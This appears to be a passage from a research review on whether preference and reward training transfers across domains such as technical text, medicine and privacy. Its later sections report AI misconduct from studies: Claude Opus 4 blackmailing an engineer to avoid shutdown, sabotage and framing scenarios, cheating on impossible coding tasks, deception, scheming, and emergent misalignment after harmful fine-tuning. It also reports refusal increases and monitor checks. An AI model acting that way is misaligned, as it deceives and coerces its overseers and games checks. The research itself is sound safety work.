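DIAL closed the whole gap between languages but only about a seventh of the gap between fragments and essays, the change most like a move to a distant domain. On the fragments-and-essays test, a simpler method that also trained the model to imitate chosen source answers did slightly better, at 0.562. The language and forum tests kept the subject the same. For example, a model trained on legal questions in English was tested on legal questions in Korean. These results are therefore weak evidence about transfer between subjects, such as from code review to medicine.

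Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on the target domain is at most the source error plus a term for the distance between the domains. They assume that both domains share one true reward function, so their bound lacks the term for conflicting standards that Ben-David and colleagues include. If privacy advice needs a different standard from technical text, matching their representations could lead the reward model to judge privacy advice by the technical standard.

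DIAL can also match the wrong examples across tasks. Wu and Choudhury describe an odd-one-out task where the source has one vegetable among fruits and the target has one fruit among vegetables. The model could match fruit with vegetables and learn the rule "not fruit", which works on the source but doesn't teach it to find the odd one out. More varied target text would make this less likely. DIAL also needs a lot of target text, and it used 130,000 unmarked examples in the safety test.

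### Tests in law, medicine and other subjects

Later studies test reward models directly on professional subjects. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that score each step of a worked solution and were trained only on maths. These models learn whether steps are correct, which is narrower than learning a preference between answers. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each exam question, and the reward scores weighted a vote among them. Compared with an unweighted vote, the strongest maths-trained model added 4.8 points in maths and 2.9 in physics, but only 0.35 in law and 0.2 in history. In a related test, a reward model trained on many subjects, including law, added 7.9 points in law, so there was room for improvement there.

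*RM-OPD* (2026) is closer to the company's situation because it trained reward models on three specialist domains and tested them on everyday chat. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.0% with one training method and fell to 58.1% with another. Both changes were small, but *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports larger gains in written answers, 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law, after reward training on medical tasks.

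*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, and people checked every mark. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model prompted to compare the answers, performed best, ranking 86.9% of the pairs correctly. The best specially trained reward model ranked 78.3% correctly. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

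But the reward models were mostly much smaller than the leading judges. Comparing each with a same-size model from the same family gives a different result.

| Underlying model | Prompted as a judge | After general reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 67.0, 68.9 and 70.9 (three reward models) |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 78.1 |

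Five of the six reward models did better on law than the matching prompted model, usually by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model gained 15 points, but this may be mostly because it is bad at following instructions to act as a judge. General preference training seems to help a little in law, but these reward models learned from broad data, so the result does not show that training on a few technical subjects would be enough.

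Training on 39,000 legal pairs did not reliably do better. It raised Qwen3-8B to 79.0% when the model learned to write out its judgements, but lowered it to 73.0% when it learned to give a single score. Showing the untrained model a reference answer raised it to 82.3%. Much of the difficulty is therefore knowing the law, which preference pairs teach poorly. *OpenReward* (2025) supports this with a reward model that looks up outside evidence before judging, and which beat other trained reward models on unfamiliar benchmarks.

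*ProMedical* (2026) found that small reward models built for medicine still had pronounced weaknesses in judging safety, although they were competitive at judging general usefulness.

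## Tests on medical claims and privacy

No one appears to have published an experiment that tunes a model on technical preference pairs and then tests it on medical claims or privacy advice, as the company with 600 pairs plans to do. In a few experiments, researchers rewarded a general trait and tested the model on medicine. In others, they trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on other subjects. The closest evidence on ordinary preference tuning comes from models tuned to make fewer false statements, trained to decline unanswerable questions, or tuned on arithmetic and then given a medical exam.

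### Factuality tuning within one field

In factuality tuning, the chosen answer in each pair is the one with fewer false claims. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, made such pairs without human labels. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. The answer with the higher share of supported claims became the chosen one. The researchers trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on these pairs, using SFT and then DPO.

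The biography data covered 296 well-known people, with ten answers for each. The medical data covered 150 common conditions, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question. Ten answers make 45 pairs and six make 15, so the training sets had at most 13,320 biography pairs and 13,500 medical pairs, and fewer if there were ties. Tian and colleagues tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct for models based on Llama-2.

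| Model | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own tuned version | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| SFT only | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Tuned on pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| Tuned on pairs ranked by model confidence | 84.6 | 70.4 |

Tuning on the Wikipedia-ranked pairs cut the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions, relative to Llama-2-Chat. The published version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, 2024), gives reductions of 53% and 50%.

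These are large gains, but in both cases the training and test data came from the same field. The 2023 version includes no test of a biography-tuned model on medical questions, so it is evidence only that factuality tuning works in medicine when the training pairs are medical.

The last row of the table comes from a method that needs no reference text. Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. With the older Llama-1, tuning on preference pairs ranked by this measure raised biography accuracy from 56.8% to 78.3% but medical accuracy only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The model's confidence may predict accuracy less well in medicine. If so, a model tuned in another domain to favor claims it is confident in would improve less on medical questions.

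The automatic scores may also overstate the medical gains. People hired online checked some of the Llama-1 answers against Wikipedia. They found an improvement of 26 points for biographies, close to the automatic method's 25, but only 18 points for medical questions, compared with the automatic method's 27.

### From biographies to other questions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested whether factuality tuning on biographies helps with other questions. They made 2,730 biography pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2,777 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained each model with five preference methods, including DPO and KTO. They tested the models on new biographies and three unfamiliar datasets, none of them medical. The first dataset contains open-ended questions that call for long answers. The second contains questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein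 was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he was awarded the 1921 prize). The third contains short factual questions, such as which languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

| Test | Prompts | Llama-2, before → after DPO | Llama-3, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (source) | 44 | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended topics | 100 | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| False premises | 986 | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
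| Short factual questions | 946 | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that performance outside biographies either improves minimally or falls, by up to 8.47%. That figure understates the worst case because it is the drop in an average over all four tests, including biographies, for Llama-3 with one of the five methods. On the false-premise test alone, the same model lost almost 36 points. They also leave out a large improvement in Llama-2's false-premise score, which all five methods raised by 11 to 21 points.

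The clearest sign of transfer is in the long answers. DPO's gain on open-ended topics was 0.38 of its gain on biographies for Llama-2 and 0.57 for Llama-3, though these ratios are rough because there were so few prompts. On the short factual questions, accuracy fell with all five methods in both models. The change of format, from paragraphs to a few words, is a more likely reason for the fall than distance between subjects. Distance is unlikely to be the reason because a question about Mila Kunis is close in subject to a biography of an actor.

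Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results. The first, which they call under-alignment, is that tuning hardly changes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions. The second, over-alignment, is that tuning changes it in the wrong way because the model has learned something irrelevant, such as writing vaguely. To tell these apart, they checked whether the untuned model would have ranked each token in the tuned model's answers lower than the tuned model did. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in answers on open-ended topics, and they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

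This conclusion fits the open-ended topics, where scores barely moved. But the comparison used only Llama-2 and did not cover the false-premise or short factual questions. Llama-3 lost 27 points on false-premise questions after DPO, so its behavior on them must have changed.

Their remedy, APEFT, adds pairs about single facts. They split the biographies into separate statements and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. If its answers about a statement were sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect, they paired a correct reply with an incorrect one. This produced 2,063 extra pairs for each model. With DPO, the extra pairs raised Llama-3's score on false premises from 56.0% to 67.3% and on short questions from 70.2% to 77.3%, but its average over the four tests was 76.2%, below the untuned model's 78.2%. With the extra pairs, three of the other four methods brought the average above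 the untuned model's.

A control experiment suggests that the form of the extra pairs matters as much as their content. Yuan and colleagues replaced the true-or-false statements in these pairs with ordinary trivia questions about the people in the training data. Compared with using biography pairs alone, adding the trivia pairs improved short factual answers but lowered false-premise scores in all ten combinations of model and method. Trivia questions always have an answer, so the models may have learned to give one even when the question makes no sense.

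The medical test asks for a verdict, not a written answer, so the company might improve its medical score more by adding technical pairs that ask for a verdict on a claim than by adding more paragraphs. In APEFT's tests, accuracy on short factual questions dropped sharply as the number of biography pairs grew.

The choice of preference method seems to matter less than the choice of test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B on about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples, using DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO. They used a larger model to judge whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. They conclude that DPO and KTO have the strongest factual robustness on unfamiliar data.

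The differences are small, however. With nearly deterministic sampling, the factuality gap between familiar prompts and a new set of general instructions was 12.5 points for KTO, 14.6 for DPO, 17.3 for PPO and 14.1 for SFT alone. On multi-step instructions, every method's gap was between −6 and 3 points. A third test used summaries, but a separate classifier scored their factuality, so its gap is the difference between two kinds of score. None of the tests was medical. The judge's agreement with human annotators on factuality was 77.6%, so differences of one or two points are hard to trust.

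### Three abilities in a medical answer

Factuality scores combine abilities that may transfer differently. Suppose the company's medical test includes the claim that a drug prevents strokes, with a summary of a study that followed 40 patients and had no comparison group. A good answer depends on three abilities:

- Knowing the fact, for example that larger trials of the drug exist and what they found.
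- Judging the evidence, which here means seeing that a study without a comparison group cannot settle the claim.
- Stating the right confidence, so that claims to which the model gives an 80% chance turn out true about 80% of the time.

An accuracy score does not measure the last of these. Three models could each give the right verdict on 80 of 100 claims but differ in the confidence they state. Model A always states 95%, which is too high. Model B always states 80%, which matches its record but doesn't help the user tell which 20 verdicts are wrong. Model C states 95% on 60 claims and gets 57 of them right, and states 57.5% on the other 40 and gets 23 right.

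The Brier score measures the difference as the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the scores are 0.18 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.13 for C. Training on technical subjects could plausibly turn Model A into Model B by lowering its confidence overall. To become Model C, it would also have to distinguish doubtful medical claims from sound ones. Igoe and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology, where a model's overall calibration carried over to an unfamiliar area but its ability to rank hypotheses did not.

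### Declining questions that nobody can answer

Aggarwal's study of August 2026 comes closest to testing judgement of evidence in isolation. Aggarwal gave twelve frontier models 40 questions about outcomes that cannot be known in advance, such as whether a price will rise over a set number of days, and varied how much market data they saw. The models made a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a full panel of indicators. In a related experiment, replacing every figure in the panel with an invented one made almost no difference.

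The models could judge the evidence but did so only when prompted. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether a question was knowable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time, and then made a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases.

Aggarwal then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the 540 invented cases about dice, coins and similar subjects. Half of the cases with unknowable answers included a detailed but useless panel of data. Aggarwal matched these with cases in which the panel settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

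Of the 540 cases, 24 were about sports and shared a question template with the sports test. To check whether the model was recalling these, Aggarwal retrained it without them. The table gives the share of unknowable questions the model declined minus the share of answerable ones it declined, in percentage points. Each cell shows the range across training runs, with the average in brackets.

| Training | Runs | Cryptocurrency | Sports | Weather |
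|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 540 cases | 6 | 62 to 100 (86) | 83 to 100 (97) | 75 to 100 (91) |
| 516 cases, no sports | 4 | 46 to 100 (70) | 83 to 100 (93) | 54 to 100 (77) |
| 540 cases, then DPO | 1 | 100 | 100 | 88 |

Sports scores hardly changed when the sports cases were removed from training, so recall of those cases does not explain them. Oddly, scores fell more on cryptocurrency and weather, which had never overlapped with the training data. Aggarwal suggests that 540 cases are close to the minimum for this training, so losing a few makes the results less stable. That is plausible, but there were only four runs without the sports cases, and each domain had only 24 unknowable questions. The table does show that a single run is unreliable, since a developer who trained once on the 516 remaining cases could have got a cryptocurrency score of 46 or 100.

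The cryptocurrency result is the most trustworthy of the three. The weather panel included a real rain forecast, and such forecasts have some value even ten days ahead, so a model that gave a similar probability may have been right to answer.

Most of this transfer came from SFT. The DPO stage continued one of the SFT runs, using pairs in which the correct refusal was preferred over a tempting forecast or a pointless web search. It raised that run's weather score from 83 to 88, while the other two were already at 100. In one version of the 40 original questions, it also cut pointless searches from 27 to 1. But on another test, the model's share of usable answers to answerable questions about the future fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, because the scoring program could not read some of its replies. The evidence about preference tuning itself therefore comes from only one run, which showed a modest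 benefit.

The model did not learn to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. When the response format left no room for reasoning, stated confidence on answerable questions averaged 84.0% across the runs trained on all 540 cases, but only 57.2% of the answers were right. When the format allowed reasoning, the trained model's stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 95.8%. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, so the model had little opportunity to learn values in between.

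Medical claims also differ from Aggarwal's questions in why the answer is unknown. Next month's price depends on events that have not happened, so no search can reveal it. A claim about a drug is usually undecided because nobody has run the right trial or because the model has not seen the results. Declining to answer is often the best response to the price question, but a person asking about a drug usually needs to know what evidence exists and what is missing.

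### From arithmetic to medical exam questions

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) directly test transfer into medicine in *Better, Faster*, though from school arithmetic rather than technical judgement. They used iterative DPO, in which a model writes ten solutions to each problem in each round and learns from pairs of correct and incorrect ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and tested it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They also trained it on MedQA and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

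The paper compares its own method, HSIR, with IRPO, an existing form of iterative DPO. HSIR changes the training data in two ways. If a failed solution reached the right answer before going wrong, HSIR cuts it off there and has the model finish it, which produces more correct solutions to hard problems. HSIR also discards correct solutions that are repetitive.

| Method and round | GSM8K (source) | MedQA (target) | MedQA (source) | GPQA (target) |
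|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO, round 1 | 91.4 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 23.7 |
| IRPO, round 2 | 92.0 | 48.4 | 63.2 | 22.6 |
| IRPO, round 3 | 91.9 | 41.3 | 60.6 | 22.5 |
| HSIR, round 1 | 91.4 | 53.5 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| HSIR, round 2 | 92.0 | 53.6 | 68.6 | 31.7 |
| HSIR, round 3 | 92.5 | 53.5 | 70.5 | 34.6 |

After the first round, IRPO barely changed the arithmetic score but reduced the medical score by 11 points, a loss that a developer tracking only arithmetic would have missed. HSIR prevented this loss, so at least part of it came from the training solutions and not from the distance between the subjects.

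However, HSIR did not improve the medical score between rounds. The cross-domain results include no score for the model before preference tuning, so the 53.5% could be a gain, a loss or no change. It is 17 points below the 70.5% that the same method reached when trained on medical questions.

Training on medical questions seemed to help with science, since HSIR's GPQA score rose by 5.8 points between the first and third rounds. But GPQA is a weak test for a model of this size. Guessing among its four options gives 25%, and IRPO scored slightly below that throughout. The percentages are consistent with GPQA's main set of 448 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 2 points. The rise is probably real, but it is much less certain than the 11-point fall in medicine.

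All these tests score only whether a model picks the right option. They give the same mark for recalling a fact as for reasoning well from the details in the question, and they don't require the model to state how sure it is. The arithmetic-to-medicine result therefore does not show whether a model's caution about medical claims would change.

### What technical pairs could teach about medicine

A model could plausibly learn part of the skill of judging evidence from the company's 600 pairs, even though they contain no medical facts. For example, a test report that leaves out two modules has the same flaw as a drug trial that leaves out older patients, since both support a narrower claim than the one someone wants to make. Other judgements need training in medicine, because the model would not learn from a router log that a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing strokes, or that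 halving a tiny risk may be of little use to a patient.

Technical pairs could also lower the model's overall confidence, because the rejected answer in each of the company's pairs claims more than the evidence shows. Training therefore never penalises the model for claiming too little, and the model might call a well-established medical claim undecided. Aggarwal's matched cases suggest, as a remedy, including pairs where the evidence settles the question and the chosen answer says so plainly. Even then, the model would learn how firm to be about patches and routers, and might still need a separate check on whether the same wording suits the strength of medical evidence.

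### Why privacy has a different standard

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information arose. To describe a case, one must specify the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing just one of these can make a proper disclosure improper.

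In the invented cases below, the information is always the same accurate blood test result.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The patient's specialist | For treatment | Proper |
| Clinic | The patient's employer | Without the patient's knowledge | Improper |
| Patient | The patient's employer | The patient's own choice | Proper |
| Clinic | An advertising company | In exchange for payment | Improper |

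A rule such as "match the claim to the evidence" cannot distinguish these four cases, because the result is equally true in each. The company's technical pairs don't vary the recipient or the terms of sharing, so training on them wouldn't teach the model to consider those factors. If the model handles these cases well after tuning, it is probably using norms it learned earlier.

Some of what the model learned could still be useful in the tracking-app case, where a model that notices missing information might ask whether the teenager knows about the app and who else can see the location data. But the same habit could also do harm. In the company's network example, the chosen answer names the log that would confirm the cause of the fault. A model that applied this habit to a parent who suspects a teenager of lying would recommend collecting the teenager's location history. Collecting more evidence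 is nearly always welcome when a router fails, but in a family it may itself invade someone's privacy.

### What existing privacy tests measure

ConfAIde and PrivacyLens are benchmarks based on contextual integrity. ConfAIde includes questions about how people would feel about particular disclosures, and tasks such as summarising a meeting that test whether a model keeps a secret. PrivacyLens gives a model the role of an assistant with access to someone's messages and files, and tests what the model reveals when writing an email or a post. It also includes direct questions about whether the disclosure would be acceptable. Models can answer these questions correctly and still reveal the information. Aggarwal found a similar gap between judgement and action with forecasts.

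No published study appears to have tuned a model on preference pairs without privacy content and measured the change on either benchmark. Testing a finished commercial model would not substitute for such a study, because its developers may well have included privacy in its training.

The closest evidence concerns refusing harmful requests. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, learned refusals extended to new prompts. The SFT model complied with 57.9% of harmful requests in one unfamiliar dataset and 91.4% in another. After DPO on the mixed general and safety data, it complied with 12.6% and 2.6%, and still rarely refused harmless requests.

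This is weak evidence about privacy. The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose categories of harm include privacy violations, so privacy was probably not new to the model. The judge's instructions for harmlessness also list privacy alongside stereotypes, ethics and many other concerns, so a model could score well despite poor judgement about privacy. And refusing to help someone find a stranger's home address is much easier than advising the parent, whose request may or may not be reasonable depending on the teenager's age, the danger and what the family has agreed.

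The company could run a better test by writing pairs of requests that differ only in the recipient or the terms, so that sharing is proper in one and improper in the other. If it counted only the pairs in which the model judged both requests correctly, a model that always advises against sharing would score zero, even though it would get half of the individual requests right. Comparing this score before and after tuning on the technical pairs would show whether the model had become better at telling proper sharing from improper sharing or had just become more cautious.

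## Rewarding good conduct in one field and testing it in others

Most of the experiments on medicine and arithmetic trained models to give better answers to one kind of question, so any general trait the models learned was a by-product. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded traits directly and tested the trained model on dozens of evaluations outside its training data.

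The researchers first checked whether good conduct is a single trait or several separate ones. They compared 13 OpenAI models' scores on 33 tests of conduct, such as deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. If one trait drove all the results, a model that did well on one test would do well on most others. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.107, although randomly shuffled scores almost never produced a figure that high. It was 0.063 after they removed differences in general ability. A model's score on one test is therefore a weak predictor of its score on another, but the scores have a small shared component that training might strengthen.

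### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The training data covered fifteen traits. One is truthfulness, which Jagadeesh and colleagues define as staying with the strongest claim the evidence supports. This is nearly the same as the rule behind the company's 600 technical pairs. Other traits include openness to correction, planning for what could go wrong, judging everyone by the same standard, and noticing when one person has power over another. The twelve domains include health, law, creative writing, mathematics, and engineering.

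A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one domain, and each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a user drafting a blog post about curcumin for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. A good answer retracts the claim, invents no new citation, and separates the evidence on Crohn's from the evidence on ulcerative colitis. In another, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a tour in 50 minutes, but changing the brightness requires a firmware update and most of the robots are working. A good answer offers the least risky plan that would still work, and a flat refusal would score badly.

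Training used reinforcement learning, with trait conversations as 5% of the data and OpenAI's standard mixture as the other 95%. A baseline model had the same starting point and trained with the same compute on the standard mixture alone.

On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 independently made tests with different formats and graders. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

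The average gain on the outside tests was a little under half of the 20-point gain on the trait conversations. That is only a rough transfer ratio, because the tests use different scales and the comparison is with an equally trained baseline instead of an untuned model. The published error bars reflect only the sample of test questions, not how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

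### Training on health alone

Some of the 53 tests concern health, which was one of the twelve training domains. To avoid this overlap, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model whose 5% contained only health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. The table shows four of the tests outside health, and higher scores are better on all of them.

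| Test | Baseline | Health-only training | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Questions about the model's own goals and conduct | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The coding result is the most striking, because a conversation about a patient's symptoms has little in common with a programming task. The coding tasks have impossible requirements, such as a running time that no program could achieve, so a model can pass the automatic checks only by cheating. The right response is to admit that the task cannot be done. Training on health conversations could teach something similar if it rewards a model for admitting that it cannot verify a study. Although the subject and format differ, a good answer in both cases may have to meet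 the same standard of not presenting something fake as real.

Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly say that tests which look very different may share an underlying tendency towards honesty, and they treat this as both part of their hypothesis and a caveat. If they are right, the coding result is evidence that a trait can transfer to a distant subject where it is also useful, but much weaker evidence about subjects with a different standard. None of the tests they name is devoted to privacy. Their trait of noticing power imbalances might help a model consider the teenager in the tracking-app case, but the company's pairs about patches and routers do not teach that trait.

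The health-only experiment also lacks a control model trained on the same health conversations with an ordinary reward. The baseline model had neither the extra health conversations nor the reward for good conduct, so either could have caused the gains. The conversations alone might explain them, since Jagadeesh and colleagues say in OpenAI's blog post on the study that models with a lot of health data do especially well on tests of alignment and safety.

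### Leaving health out

Another model was trained on trait conversations from every domain except health and science. It still beat the baseline on health and mental-health tests, including one graded on criteria written by physicians. Its gains were similar to those of the model trained on all twelve domains, which had beaten the baseline on nine of ten such tests.

This is the closest published result to the company's plan to train on technical subjects and test on medical claims. But the trait conversations came from about ten domains, including law and education, whereas the company has three technical subjects. The rest of the training probably also included medicine, since OpenAI says it uses health data at several stages.

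Two sample answers from the model trained on all twelve domains show what could change in practice. A user with itchy eyes every spring asked for a definite diagnosis. The baseline called it classic hay fever, while the trait-trained model said hay fever was the best fit but that it could not diagnose anyone for certain online. The added caution does little for that user. Another user was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, and asked only for calming films. The baseline listed some, while the trait-trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, a change in judgement as well as wording. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples do not show how common either kind of change was.

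### Checking the reward and the refusals

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations alone had caused the gains by training a model on the same twelve-domain conversations but rewarding it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the model was rewarded for doing in difficult situations, and exposure to those situations was not enough.

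More frequent refusals could also explain the trait-trained model's higher scores. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared scores on prompts that neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

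That average overstates the transfer, because seven of the 20 tests measure the traits the model was trained on. The gain on the other 13 averages about 0.06 and varies widely.

| Test | Refusals, baseline → trait-trained | Gain where neither model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% → 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% → 30.6% | +0.072 |
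| HealthBench (OpenAI's internal version) | 4.7% → 8.4% | +0.018 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | −0.003 |

Refusals cannot explain the improvement on coding, since the trait-trained model refused fewer of those tasks. But on the last two tests, almost none of the gain remains once refusals are removed. This method may understate the real improvement, because it also discards prompts where refusing was the right answer. The rise in refusals on medical questions from 0.7% to 8.5% is a warning to the company that a model can become more cautious in medicine without being trained more heavily on it than on other subjects.

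The coding improvement also varies between checks. In a separate check of whether a monitor could spot bad conduct from the model's written reasoning, the rate of misaligned conduct on impossible coding tasks was 49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the model trained on all twelve domains. On anti-scheming tasks in the same check, the rate fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. The two sets of coding results may use different tasks or scoring rules, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on a single coding score.

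### Real conversations and general ability

A model might also behave better only when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used real user data with privacy protections, which makes them harder to recognise. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit, or the baseline may have had less room to improve on real conversations. Either way, 3.6 points is probably a better guide to the effect in ordinary use than the overall average of 9.1.

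The trait conversations did not reduce general ability on the tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues ran. The trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering tasks. It is not obvious why conversations about honesty and risk would improve software engineering. The model may have been better trained in general, which could explain some of its gains on conduct.

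### Resisting harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to undo the good conduct by starting each conversation with instructions to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health and mental-health tests, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while that of the model trained on all twelve domains fell less than half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply become harder to instruct.

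They then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, where a model also behaves badly in unrelated areas. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Model with no reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
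| Questions about the model's own goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. This does not show that the traits were responsible, because the other model had no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might protect a model similarly. They could have tested this by comparing the trait-trained model with the baseline from their main experiment.

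### Stories about good and bad AI

A much cheaper way to shape conduct would be to train a model on documents about AI systems that behave well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with large numbers of machine-written documents in which an AI faces a choice and takes either the good option or the bad one. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to repeat the effect in a more realistic setting. Midtraining comes between the first training on general text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

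The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 340 million tokens, and the second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

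The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about an AI's choices, the version that had read about good AI did best and the one that had read about bad AI did worst. The difference was smaller on questions taken from a textbook than on the questions used to generate the documents.
- On five of seven chat tests, the two versions that had read documents scored about the same. On the other two, each did better once. Both did at least as well as the version that had read none.
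- On agentic tests, in which a model acts through a series of steps, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may improve chat answers by making AI conduct more prominent to the model, which would explain why documents about bad AI sometimes helped. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and the study tested only one kind of document. Still, a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the method worked.

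### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic had better results with a different approach. In earlier research, it had put models in fictional scenarios where they could protect themselves or reach a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs in some scenarios.

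In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning on chat conversations in which the model did not use tools. They think this had been enough for chat but did not carry over to situations where the model acted on its own. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, bad conduct in these scenarios fell only slightly and then levelled off. This is evidence from a production model that preference training can fail when the task format changes, even though honesty and respect for the law apply in both formats.

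Kutasov and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. They averaged the rate of bad conduct over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it acts well and discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
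| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of demonstrations had little effect, although each one showed the model declining an opportunity much like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better demonstrations by giving the model extra instructions when it wrote its answers, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers more often explained why the model would not take the unethical option. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasons" to mean this visible explanation, since they had switched off the model's private reasoning.

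They also used Anthropic's existing preference model to select the best demonstrations, but this worked even less well than selecting answers that avoided the bad action. They think the preference model was a poor judge of conduct in this setting.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to distant transfer. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automatic defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour.

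Most of that success came from the quality of the answers. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad conduct was 19%, close to the 22% without extra training, so the choice of subject contributed little by itself.

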